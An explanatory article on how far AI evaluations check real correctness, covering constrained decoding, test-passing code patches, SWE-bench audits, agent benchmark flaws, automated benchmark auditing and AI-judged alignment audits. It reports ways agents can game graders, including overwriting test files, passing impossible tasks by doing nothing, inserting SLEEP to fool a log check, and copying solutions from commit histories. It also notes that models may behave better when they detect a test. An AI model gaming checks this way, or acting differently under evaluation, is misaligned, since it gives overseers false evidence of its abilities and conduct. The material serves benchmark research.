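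The failure rate in Verma's study ranged from 3.5 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 66.1 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. The larger Claude Opus 4.8 failed 4.9 per cent of the time. Most failures had little to do with the facts. In 681 of 1,126 cases, the model had wrapped its JSON in code-block markers. Removing the markers made 48 per cent of these outputs valid, and most of the rest contained text that was too long. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 28 times. Length limits caused 18 of those failures, and all 18 outputs passed unchanged once Verma raised the limits.

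When an output fails a check, many systems send the error message back and let the model try again. In Verma's tests, all 475 of Haiku's first attempts failed, but 451 of the tasks ended in a valid output after this feedback. The message describes a broken rule, so the model can fix the output without rereading the source. Verma tested only whether outputs were valid, so the results don't show how many of the 451 were correct.

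### Does forcing a format change the content?

There is a proof that constrained decoding, on its own, can't make the right answer less likely. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, start from P, the probability that the model writes the right answer without constraints. At each step t along that answer, let Z<sub>t</sub> be the total probability of the tokens that the schema allows. Constrained decoding divides the probability of the next right token by Z<sub>t</sub>, so over T tokens the probability of the right answer becomes

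P / (Z<sub>1</sub> × Z<sub>2</sub> × … × Z<sub>T</sub>)

Each Z<sub>t</sub> is at most 1, so the result is at least P. The proof assumes that the prompt and any reasoning before the answer stay the same, and that the schema allows the right answer.

Experiments with eleven open models agreed with the proof. With the same prompt and format, constrained decoding did as well as unconstrained decoding or better. The most consistent gains, up to 17.4 per cent, came from schemas that ruled out more wrong answers, such as one that required exactly four letters for a puzzle about joining the last letters of four names. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) likewise reports that enforcing the full schema produced more exactly correct JSON than enforcing only JSON's grammar, and that using no constraint produced the least.

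The proof doesn't rule out valid wrong answers becoming more likely too. Suppose a field allows only "approved" and "rejected", and a model reading an insurance claim would, without that constraint, write "approval refused" nine times in ten and "rejected" once in ten. With the constraint, once the model has written "appro" it can only finish with "ved", so it approves the claim nine times in ten. The right answer, "rejected", keeps its 10 per cent, as the proof guarantees. But without the constraint, the other nine outputs in ten would have failed the schema, and someone could have looked at them. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) describes the underlying weakness, which is that the decoder checks each token without accounting for the output it leads to.

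In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) found a similar trade-off in three models with fewer than three billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone or laptop. On simple puzzles, enforcing a schema raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5 to 100 per cent. The share that was both usable and right barely changed, from 12 to 11 per cent, while the share that was valid but wrong rose from 49.5 to 88.9 per cent.

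In Ray's most striking result, one of these models turned 200 requests into calendar entries. Every entry was valid with or without enforcement, but the share that were right fell from 91.5 per cent with the schema only in the prompt to 48 per cent with enforcement. A request for a 30-minute meeting, for example, became a valid entry of 180 minutes. The drop is harder to explain. By the proof, masking tokens can't have caused it alone if the prompts were identical, unless the decoder blocked the spacing, field order or other formatting the model would have used in its right answers. All 104 wrong entries under enforcement had the wrong duration, and 102 had no other mistake, which looks more like a fault in one set-up than a general loss of ability. Format checks would still have let all 104 into a calendar.

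Asking a model for a specific format can lower its accuracy even before the format is enforced. Lee and colleagues tested six open models on maths, science and logic, asking for answers in JSON and three other formats. The request alone lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcement lowered it by another 1.6. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports nearly the opposite for the models it tested. The request changed accuracy by anything from a loss of 5.7 points to a gain of 3.4, while enforcement lowered it by between 1.2 and 25.3 points. The size and source of the loss evidently depend on the model and the set-up.

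Models seem to lose much of this accuracy because they have to work out the answer and format it at the same time. When Lee and colleagues let the models answer freely and then convert the answer in a second step, most of the lost accuracy came back. Fan (2026) got a similar result on hard maths problems in *Capacity, Not Format*. Haiku 4.5 scored 89 per cent in plain text, 54 per cent when it had to reason inside a long JSON form, and 82 per cent when it reasoned first and filled in the form afterwards.

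Stronger models lose less accuracy when asked for JSON, but they can still lose some. Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89 per cent on Fan's hard problems with or without JSON. On problems from the AIME, a harder maths competition, Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2 to 91.0 per cent with JSON, a difference of seven answers out of 133. Lee and colleagues found little or no loss in three recent commercial models, including Haiku 4.5, which did very badly in Fan's test. Fan's form was much longer, and Haiku often reached the length limit before finishing it, so its result there reflects the form and the limit more than the use of JSON.

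Enforcing a format may change nothing if the model already follows it. *Inference for Reasoning Models* also tested function calls, in which a model requests an action from other software and supplies the details. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B produced valid calls every time without enforcement, and adding it changed their accuracy by 0.0 points. But Mistral named the right function with the right details in only 54.5 per cent of cases. When no available function suited the request and it should have called none, it made a call anyway 54 per cent of the time.

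## Is code that passes its tests correct?

Software has its own format checks, since a program has to parse and, in many languages, compile. Developers can also test a program by running it on a chosen input and comparing the result with the expected one. A test checks correctness for that input, but passing it shows only that the program could be right for other inputs. Nobody can check every case without a formal proof, which can cover all inputs at once. Even a function that adds two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs.

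Suppose a bank uses the following function to calculate a customer's balance after a withdrawal. If the withdrawal is larger than the balance, the function should refuse it and leave the balance unchanged.

```python
def withdraw(balance, amount):
    new_balance = balance - amount
    if new_balance <= 0:
        new_balance = balance
    return new_balance
```

The function has a bug. A customer who withdraws the whole balance should end up with 0, but the third line treats this as an overdraft and rejects the withdrawal. The right fix is to change `<=` to `<`. Deleting the third and fourth lines would also make the bank's three tests pass.

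| Balance | Withdrawal | Right answer | Original function | After the deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 80 | 0 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 100 | 150 (not tested) | 100 | 100 | −50 |

After the deletion, the function passes all three tests and lets anyone withdraw any amount.

Developers often judge a set of tests by its coverage, the share of the code that the tests run. Coverage doesn't reveal the deletion here because it doesn't account for missing code. The three tests run all five lines of the original function and all three lines that remain after the deletion, so coverage is 100 per cent both times. A fourth test that withdraws 150 from a balance of 100 would catch the deletion. But a patch that changed the 0 in the third line to −20 would pass all four tests and let customers overdraw by almost 20 euros.

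### Patches that delete the problem

Researchers in automated program repair faced this problem long before language models could write useful code. Their tools start with a program that fails at least one of its tests, generate many small changes, and accept a change if the program then passes every test. An accepted change is called a plausible patch, and it is correct only if it removes the defect.

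*An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined the repairs reported for three such tools. GenProg recombines the patches that pass the most tests, RSRepair searches at random, and AE searches without randomness. The last row of the table shows Kali, a tool Qi and colleagues built.

| Tool | Defects reportedly fixed | Defects with a plausible patch | Defects with a correct patch |
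|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | – | 27 | 3 |

For at least half of the defects that each of the three older tools had supposedly fixed, none of the patches gave the right output even on the test inputs. Some of the tests had checked only that the program exited with code 0, which usually means it finished without an error, and not whether its output was right. So the experiments had accepted patches on a plausibility check, although they seemed to be checking the program's results.

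GenProg and AE produced a correct patch for only one in nine of the defects for which they produced a plausible one. For every incorrect patch, Qi and colleagues wrote a test that exposed the fault. Most of the plausible patches simply removed functionality, as the bad repair to the bank's function does. Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches (it often found several for one defect), 104 were equivalent to a single deletion, such as removing a block of code or returning early from a function. Some of these patches removed useful features or created new security holes.

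Qi and colleagues built Kali to test how much the other three tools' more complex searches had added. Kali can only delete a line or block, force a condition to be always true or always false, or insert a return statement. It still matched or beat the other tools on both counts. They don't recommend it for fixing bugs, but its patches often point to the lines that need changing.

The tests may have been good enough for the people who wrote them. A programmer who knows what an overdraft check is for will rarely delete it to make a test pass, so the tests mainly have to catch accidental mistakes. But a tool that tries change after change and keeps whatever passes will find incorrect changes that the tests don't catch.

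Stricter tests stopped GenProg from accepting bad patches but didn't help it find correct ones. Qi and colleagues corrected the faulty test scripts, added tests that exposed the bad patches, and ran the tool again on the defects it had patched incorrectly. It found no patches. One explanation is that its search space contained few correct patches. Another is that its search had almost no guidance, because most of the programs failed only one test to begin with, so a patch either passed everything or scored no better than the unpatched program.

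The benchmark also included tasks that weren't bug fixes. By Qi and colleagues' count, 36 of the 105 "defects" were deliberate changes to what the program did. A tool was unlikely to produce a new feature by rearranging old code.

A fairer way to grade a patch is to use tests that were not used to produce it. Smith, Barr and colleagues did this in the same year in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, with 998 buggy programs from an introductory C course. The six assignments had model solutions of only 13 to 24 lines, and each had two independent sets of tests. The instructor wrote one set from the task description, and software generated most of the other to run every branch of a model solution. The researchers used one set to repair each program with GenProg and RSRepair (then called TrpAutoRepair), and the other to grade the result.

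Many patches overfitted, passing the tests used in the repair but failing the independent ones. When a program already passed most of its tests, the tools were as likely to break an independent test as to fix one. Higher test coverage helped, and the instructor's tests led to better patches than the generated ones. Combining several patches for the same bug made little difference, perhaps because they failed in the same cases.

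The students also overfitted, and the tools did no worse. The students never saw the instructor's tests, but after each submission they learned how many they had passed. They could resubmit as often as they liked, and their grade depended on the number passed. Smith and colleagues caution that short programs by beginners may not resemble professional software, so the comparison doesn't show that the tools do as well as working programmers.

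### What maintainers would merge

Language models repair software far better than GenProg did, but researchers have mostly graded them the same way. For two years the usual benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. For each problem, the model receives an issue (a bug report or a request for a change) and the project's code from before the fix, then writes a patch without seeing the tests. Some of the tests fail on the old code and should pass with the patch. Others already pass and should still pass afterward, to check that the patch hasn't broken something else.

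In a study published in March 2026, an organisation that evaluates AI models asked whether patches that pass the tests would be useful to the projects. Four active maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project's code, reviewed 296 patches by five models. The patches covered 95 of the 500 problems, from three projects. The maintainers didn't know who or what had written each patch, and they either accepted it or asked for changes, as they would in their normal work.

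Because maintainers disagree with each other and with their own past decisions, the researchers mixed in 47 patches by human programmers that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 68 per cent of them. The study therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34 per cent acceptance rate scored 50. After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were on average 24 percentage points below the scores from the automatic tests, compared with 35 points before it. Maintainers would not have merged about half of the patches that passed the tests.

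The adjustment assumes that a good patch by a model has the same 68 per cent chance of being accepted as a good patch by a person, and that maintainers never accept a bad patch. If they sometimes accept bad patches, the share of good patches is lower than the adjusted score.

Some rejected patches may still work. The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection: the patch didn't resolve the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for instance because it was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. The first two are failures of function, which better tests could in principle catch. A patch rejected for quality may do exactly what the issue requires but be hard to maintain, so whether it counts as correct depends on whether the specification includes maintainability.

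The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches also failed to do the main thing the issue required. With Claude Opus 4, many problems that had previously failed the tests failed only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly in quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Anthropic models. Because some patches failed only on quality, the 24 points are not the share of patches that don't work.

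Style preferences explain only part of the gap between the maintainers' judgments and the test results. The maintainers also estimated how close each patch was to something they could merge. Even when every patch rated above 80 per cent counted as a pass, the models' scores were only about half their test scores. About 85 per cent of the human patches met that threshold.

The gap looks larger in working time. The researchers estimated how long a person would need for a task that the model had a 50% chance of completing. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate was about 50 minutes when based on the automatic tests and 8 minutes when based on the maintainers' decisions. Both estimates are rough because most of the tasks were short and the researchers had to extrapolate.

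The researchers don't think they found a limit on what models can do. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would revise the patch after the first review. Better instructions might also have fixed much of the quality problem. The maintainers were reviewing old issues without their usual automatic tools, and may have recognised some of the human patches. They were more lenient than usual in one respect, because they ignored missing tests. The newest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025, so the rates are a poor guide to models at the end of 2026. There was some evidence that the maintainers' scores were rising more slowly than the automatic ones, but it disappeared when the researchers kept only the models that had been the best of their time.

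### Tests that reject right answers

The maintainers mostly reviewed patches that had passed the tests, so the study was designed to find false acceptances. They also reviewed a few failed patches, covering 27 issues, and the tests had rejected a valid fix in only one of those issues. That suggests a false rejection rate close to zero. In an audit published the month before, OpenAI had reached a very different conclusion.

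OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined the 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of the 138, although experts had screened the whole set in 2024 to remove unfair tests.

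The most common flaw, in 35.5 per cent of the audited problems, was a test that required details of one particular solution. In one problem from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue. If a model correctly solves the problem with a function called something else, every test in the file fails before it runs. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests covered work that the issue didn't describe. One problem from sympy, a mathematics library, came from a patch that fixed three issues, and the tests checked all three even though the model was given the description of only one.

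The two findings conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI audited the problems that a strong model kept failing, where unfair tests are concentrated. The flaws it found affect 82 problems, or about 16 per cent of the full 500. The maintainers' 27 issues weren't a random sample, and many of the older models' failed patches were probably wrong, so fair tests would have rejected them too.

Unfair tests matter more as models improve. If no honest solution could pass the 82 flawed problems, a perfect programmer would score 83.6 per cent on SWE-bench Verified. The best published score at the time was 80.9 per cent, up only six points in half a year. The flawed problems may partly explain why the models' ability seemed to level off.

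Some models passed the unfair tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter named `edit_only` that the issue didn't clearly call for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled from the project's release notes that a later version had introduced a parameter of that name. OpenAI then probed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task for some problems. The issues and their solutions are public, so they had ended up in the models' training data. When only one particular solution can pass a test, passing it may be better evidence that the model has seen the solution than that it can program.

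OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set built in a similar way. Later in 2026 it withdrew that recommendation. The best pass rate on Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* used an automatic filter to pick out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents with access to the code investigated these tasks, a researcher made the final decision, and 200 were judged to be broken. In a separate review, five engineers examined each of the 286 tasks, and 249 were judged to be broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the 731 tasks are broken.

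Good solutions could fail because some tests were too strict, some enforced requirements that the model could not have inferred, and some task descriptions pointed towards the wrong behaviour. But the audit also found tests that checked too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete solution could pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of all the tasks, and the agents chose it in 4.1 per cent. Even the higher figure may be too low, because the filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, and a test that passes every attempt produces no such records.

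The pass rate of 80.3 per cent looks surprisingly high given the audit. Leaving aside the tasks with overly lenient tests, the engineers' figures imply that about 25 per cent of the tasks were unfair to the model. If those tasks were impossible, no model could score above about 75 per cent. Models must therefore have passed some of them, whether by guessing the hidden requirement, remembering the project, or looking up the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of every change to the code.

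### Why the direction of the error changes

Tests accept some wrong patches and reject some right ones. For example, a set of tests might accept 30 per cent of wrong patches (f = 0.3) and reject 10 per cent of right ones (r = 0.1). By the earlier formula for the gap between pass rate and accuracy, which mistake has the larger effect depends on the model.

| Patches that are right | Patches that pass | Error in the score |
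|---|---|---|
| 20% | 42% | 22 points too high |
| 50% | 60% | 10 points too high |
| 75% | 75% | None |
| 90% | 84% | 6 points too low |

The tests are the same in every row, but most errors are false acceptances for weak models and false rejections for strong ones. This fits the history reasonably well. In 2015 the problem was that bad patches passed the tests, while by 2026 OpenAI was finding good patches that failed them.

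Adding more tests and making them more exact can catch more incorrect solutions, but it can also cause correct ones to fail. For example, a test that requires a particular function name or the exact wording of an error message will reject working solutions that use different ones. Programmers wrote many of the unfair tests in SWE-bench to check one particular patch, so referring to that patch's function names did no harm. The tests became unfair when researchers reused them to grade other solutions.

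### Grading for mergeability

Newer benchmarks try to reduce both kinds of error. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version of FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Cognition had more than 20 maintainers of open-source projects write the tasks, rather than collecting them automatically from old patches. Each task took more than 40 hours, and the maintainers also set the criteria for merging a patch.

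| What the grader checks | How |
|---|---|
| The patch solves the problem | It runs hidden tests |
| The patch solves it in an unexpected way | A language model adapts names and wording in the tests or the code, and the tests then run |
| The agent's own tests are worth having | It runs them on the old, broken code, where they have to fail |
| Nothing else has broken, and the code builds and follows style rules | It runs the project's own commands |
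| The patch stays within the task | It limits which files and how many lines may change |
| The code is well written | A language model compares it with the maintainer's criteria |

The third check is easy to run. The grader counts an agent's test only if it fails on the broken code. For the bank's function, an agent might add a test that withdraws 30 from 100. The grader rejects this test because the broken code passes it too, so passing it is no evidence that the repair worked. A test that withdraws the full 100 counts because the broken code fails it.

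Each task's author also had to try to get a wrong solution accepted, as a lazy or dishonest programmer might, and then write a valid solution unlike the expected one to see whether it would fail. Lu and colleagues report an 81 per cent improvement over other leading benchmarks, but in one place the figure refers to all misclassifications and in another only to false positives compared with SWE-Bench Pro. The figure is also Cognition's assessment of its own product. The adapted tests add another risk, because a language model that adjusts a test to fit a patch could stop the test from catching a real fault.

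Some criteria are blockers, and a patch that misses any of them scores zero. The others add to the score according to their weight. Code that works can still score zero. In one task, the agent had to send all of a program's warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for only the first line of a long warning and wrote the remaining lines directly to the error output. The user would see the same text, but if someone later changed where warnings go, the message would split in two, so the maintainer had made this requirement a blocker.

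Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released on 27 October, has 43 per cent more blocking criteria than the previous version, 1.1, and its reference solutions change 89 per cent more lines. It also puts more weight on thoroughness, which means meeting unstated requirements that a careful programmer would infer. If the bank's transfer function contained the same faulty comparison, a thorough agent would fix that as well.

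The models' scores were further apart on version 2.0 than on version 1.1. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6 to 45.5 per cent and the open-weight model Kimi K3 from 44.2 to 17.7, which widened the gap between them from about 10 points to about 28. GPT-6 Astra fell from 53.3 to 42.8 per cent, and Gemini 4 Argon from 47.5 to 26.3. Cognition made the tasks larger and the grading stricter, so it isn't possible to tell from the scores alone how much each change contributed to the fall.

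On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 49.1 per cent. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) gives the other results in the company's comparison as 42.8 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and 41.1 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The comparison with Carbon wasn't on equal terms, because Carbon ran at a medium effort setting and Fable at a very high one. More effort doesn't always raise the score, since Fable scored lower at its maximum setting, which cost several times as much per task.

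Fable's score of 49.1 per cent is a lower bound on the share of its patches that clear every blocker, not the share that a maintainer would merge. A patch that misses a blocker gets no marks, and one that clears them all can still lose marks for quality, so the share that clear every blocker is probably higher than the score.

A maintainer's approval isn't proof of correctness. In 80 per cent of the tasks in FrontierCode 2.0, the reference solution differs from the patch the project merged, in many cases because reviewers found subtle errors in the merged patch. During one of Cognition's audits, an AI agent found a security vulnerability in code that a project had already accepted, and Cognition reported it to the maintainers.

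## How much of AI evaluation checks the truth?

An evaluation can mislead even when its grader makes no mistakes. The grader has to establish that the model did the task, and doing the task has to show the ability or trait that the score is meant to measure. A claim that a model is honest or follows a company's rules depends on the choice of task as much as on the grading.

τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, shows how the two can come apart. An AI agent, meaning a model that uses tools and acts over several steps, talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database. Some of the airline tasks are impossible on purpose, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent should recognise this and leave the booking alone, so the grader checks that the database hasn't changed. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic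 Benchmarks*, point out that an agent that does nothing at all passes every one of these tasks. They make up 38 per cent of the airline set, and an agent built on GPT-4o scored only 35 per cent on the whole set.

The grader checked the right evidence and was correct about the database. But an unchanged database doesn't show that the agent knew the ticket rules. If agents that know the rules and agents that do nothing both always pass, a pass provides 0 bits of evidence about whether an agent knows them.

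Zhu and colleagues call the two requirements outcome validity and task validity. An evaluation has outcome validity if the grader passes a result exactly when the agent has done the task. It has task validity if an agent can do the task exactly when it has the ability being tested.

### Flaws in agent benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues turned the two requirements into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and added a third part on how developers report results. They applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in reporting. They also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, in which agents attack websites with known security holes.

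| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | Agents could overwrite the test files | Up to 100% with no task solved |
| τ-bench (airline tasks) | Doing nothing passed the impossible tasks | 38% with no task attempted |
| CVE-Bench | The grader looked for a word in a log | 32.5 points too high |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Random tests varied the numbers in the input but not its shape or memory layout | About 31 points too high |
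| WebArena (using websites) | The grader ignored irrelevant extra text, and an AI judge accepted some empty replies | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| OSWorld (tasks in the Chrome browser) | Websites had changed, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low for one agent |

The flaw in CVE-Bench came from a plausibility check. An attacker can extract secrets from a database by sending queries that make it pause if a guess is right, then timing the replies. The command for a pause is SLEEP, so the grader searched the database log for that word. An agent could pass by putting SLEEP anywhere in a query, even where the database would never run it.

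Running a program against tests only checks its correctness if the program's author can't rewrite the tests. In SWE-Lancer, the grader ran tests from a password-protected archive that the agent could access. Anyone could list and replace the archive's contents without the password, so an agent could swap a real test for one that always passes.

The "seven out of ten" figure includes any benchmark with a flaw, however small. WebArena's score was off by a few points, whereas SWE-Lancer's could be entirely fictitious. The ten were popular benchmarks in 2025, and their developers may have fixed them since. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) applies the checklist to a new benchmark in which agents try to improve published machine-learning results. A separate agent calculates each score by running the benchmark's standard evaluation code on test data that the competing agent can't access. By the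 checklist's standards, the main gap is that no human researchers tried the same tasks.

### Auditing benchmarks with language models

Checking a benchmark by hand takes experts a long time, so researchers have started giving the work to language models. The largest attempt is the Auto Benchmark Audit of May 2026, described in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026). Claude Opus 4.7 inspected 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. For each task, it read the instructions, grading code and reference answer, then looked for faults in the instructions, computing environment and grading. The audit classed an issue as major if expertise in the subject couldn't overcome it, such as a requirement that the instructions never mention.

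| Domain | Benchmarks | Tasks audited | Tasks with a major issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and alignment | 22 | 3,900 | 42.2% |
| Medicine | 17 | 4,014 | 41.5% |
| Professional work | 8 | 1,160 | 38.4% |
| Science | 15 | 3,233 | 25.7% |
| Images and text | 37 | 8,330 | 24.7% |
| Agents and tool use | 23 | 3,337 | 20.6% |
| Retrieval | 8 | 2,210 | 17.1% |
| Coding | 24 | 5,041 | 14.1% |
| Mathematics | 14 | 3,060 | 13.2% |
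| All | 168 | 34,285 | 25.7% |

In mathematics, where a grader usually only has to compare two numbers, 65 per cent of the issues were in the instructions. In safety and alignment, 51 per cent were in the grading. Wang and colleagues attribute this to benchmarks using AI judges and lists of criteria to grade answers with many aspects.

The rate of major issues varies widely among the safety benchmarks. The auditor found them in 197 of 200 tasks from BenchmarkCards and 115 of 116 from PrefCleanBench, but in only 12 of 150 from DeceptionBench. Without the first two, the safety figure would fall to about 37 per cent, below medicine and professional work, though medicine has outliers too. The evidence that safety benchmarks have a high rate of faults is therefore stronger than the evidence that safety is the worst domain.

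The auditor makes mistakes too. When people reviewed 56 of the major issues it reported, they fully confirmed 73 per cent and at least partly confirmed 91 per cent. Wang and colleagues also checked what it missed by comparing its findings with 21 faults that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, had independently repaired. An earlier Claude model in the same set-up had found 14 of them, or 17 counting partial matches.

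Wrongly flagged tasks raise the reported share of tasks with major issues, and missed ones lower it. If 73 per cent of the flagged tasks had a major issue and the auditor caught two-thirds of all such tasks, the true share would be about 28 per cent, close to the 25.7 per cent reported. This estimate is rough because the reviewed issues came from 12 benchmarks that developers often cite for their models' abilities, and the auditor may do better or worse on safety tasks. In the main audit, the auditor worked from the files alone. On a smaller set of benchmarks, it could also read records of agents attempting the tasks, and the files-only audit had caught only about half of the major issues it found with those records.

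The audit is better suited to finding graders that are too strict than graders that are too lenient. The auditor judges how serious an issue is by whether most of five experienced developers, given only the instructions, could produce a solution that the tests accept. A grader that accepted every solution would easily pass this check. The written definition of a major issue includes tests that are too broad, but the scores suggest that the auditor mostly found tests that were too strict, at least in programming. Removing the flagged tasks raised the models' average results on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2 by nearly 10 per cent, which means that models had failed the flagged tasks more often than the rest.

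BenchGuard, an earlier tool described in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), works in a similar way. It uses a language model to look for contradictions between the four parts of a task: the instructions, the reference solution, the grading script and the environment. In one task from ScienceAgentBench, the instructions required a list of drugs written as SMILES strings, which encode molecular structure. The grading script searched the list for the name "Foscarnet", so an agent that followed the instructions would fail. In another, the instructions named one data file and the reference solution used a different one.

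Nine subject experts and the benchmark's creators had reviewed the 102 tasks in ScienceAgentBench several times, yet BenchGuard found 12 defects that the creators then confirmed. Tu and colleagues also compared BenchGuard's findings on 50 bioinformatics tasks with 24 issues that experts had identified independently. The combined findings of five models exactly matched 20 of those issues, and auditing all 50 tasks cost less than $15.

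Much of this auditing is itself a consistency check, like checking that the net amount and the VAT on an invoice add up to the total. The contradiction over Foscarnet proves that something is wrong, but an expert has to decide whether to change the instructions or the script. If the instructions, the solution and the script all contain the same scientific mistake, they are consistent, and the auditor can notice the mistake only if it knows the science.

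### Failures that were successes

A third audit, *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026), examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. In each run, an agent had operated websites or desktop software. Two language models reviewed every run and its screenshots, and two groups of people reviewed 104 of the runs, including all those on which the models disagreed.

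They concluded that 15.3 per cent of the failures were not the agent's fault. In 10.7 per cent, the agent had done the task but the grader had rejected the result. For example, one agent correctly listed the book recommendations that a WebArena task asked for, but the grader's text matching rejected the list. In another 4.7 per cent, the task was broken. For example, an OSWorld task asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery.

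The rate of wrong verdicts varied with what the grader consulted. WorkArena, which looks up specific records in a business database, had no wrong verdicts among 24 failures. WebArena, which often compares text, had five among 23. These samples are too small to rank the benchmarks, and the overall rate is also uncertain (95 per cent confidence interval 10.4 to 22.0 per cent). On the 104 runs that everybody reviewed, one model marked 7.7 per cent of the verdicts as wrong, and one group of people marked 20.2 per cent.

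The reviewers' results also depended on the evidence they had. With the screenshots, the two language models found 14 and 10 successes that the graders had rejected, compared with 8 and 6 without the screenshots.

The 10.7 per cent is a share of runs marked as failures, so it isn't the false rejection rate *r*, which is a share of right results. Suppose 11 of 100 runs marked as failures were really successes. If the grader also passed 100 runs, and all of them were successes, it rejected 11 of 111 successes, and *r* is 10 per cent. If it passed only 20 runs, again all successes, it rejected 11 of 31, and *r* is 35 per cent. Dong and colleagues didn't examine any runs marked as successes, so their audit can't show how often an agent passed without doing the task.

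None of these audits counts the share of evaluations that rest on plausibility alone. The closest evidence is Wang and colleagues' finding that about half the issues in safety benchmarks lie in the grading, but they group together graders that are too lenient, graders that are too strict and wrong reference answers. They also left out benchmarks with inherently subjective grading, where a verdict is most likely to depend on how good an answer looks. And a plausibility check that works as its designers intended need not count as a fault. A proper count would have to record what information each grader uses to reach a verdict.

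### What alignment evaluations consult

One can at least do this for the main kinds of alignment evaluation, the tests of whether a model behaves as people intend.

| Evaluation | What the verdict consults | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI judge scores transcripts | The conversation and a list of criteria | How the model behaved in that conversation | How it behaves with real users and real tools |
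| An auditor looks for a planted fault | The fault that researchers put into the model | Whether the auditor found that fault | Whether it would find faults that nobody planted |
| An honesty test elicits the model's belief separately | The model's answers to neutral questions | Whether its answers contradict each other | Whether the neutral answers reflect all it has learned |
| The model answers multiple-choice questions about values | The option it picks | Which option it picks | Whether it acts accordingly |

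Only the planted-fault audit has an answer that somebody knew beforehand, and what it tests is the auditor.

### Transcripts scored by an AI judge

Anthropic relies heavily on this method. In its automated behavioural audit, one model investigates another in simulated situations, and a third model scores the result. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of the method, reports 2,300 sessions for each model tested, based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios, with scores on roughly 30 aspects of behaviour. The investigator writes the instructions, plays the user, and invents the results when the model under test calls a tool. It can also rewind a conversation to try something else.

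Anthropic uses these scores to make broad comparisons between its models. It describes Claude Opus 5 as its most aligned model to date on the audit, and reports that Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than one of its Opus models on overall misaligned behaviour.

This evidence is stronger for some questions than for others. Suppose the scenario gives the model an email tool and forbids it to write to anyone outside the company. The transcript records every message the model tried to send, so the judge can check whether it broke the rule. But the transcript doesn't show whether the same model would break the rule with a real email account.

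Anthropic drew this distinction when it tested a version of Mythos 5.1, trained to help without refusing, on influence campaigns. The model scored within the range associated with the company's threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive, partly because the model had been trying to persuade simulated people. The test therefore did not measure whether it could change real people's minds.

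A model may also detect that a situation is artificial and behave better than it otherwise would. Anthropic has used Petri, its open-source tool for such audits, to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, along with measures to make the simulations more realistic so that models are less likely to detect them. The current documentation, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, lists more than 170 scenarios and a judge that applies the same criteria to all of them. This makes scores easier to compare, but the judge can also repeat the same mistake across scenarios.

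These assessments also use evidence from outside the audit. The one for Claude Mythos Preview includes reports from pilot use and monitoring of the model's behaviour during training. Pilot users are doing real work, so their reports can reveal behaviour that the scenario designers didn't think of.

### Audits of models with planted faults

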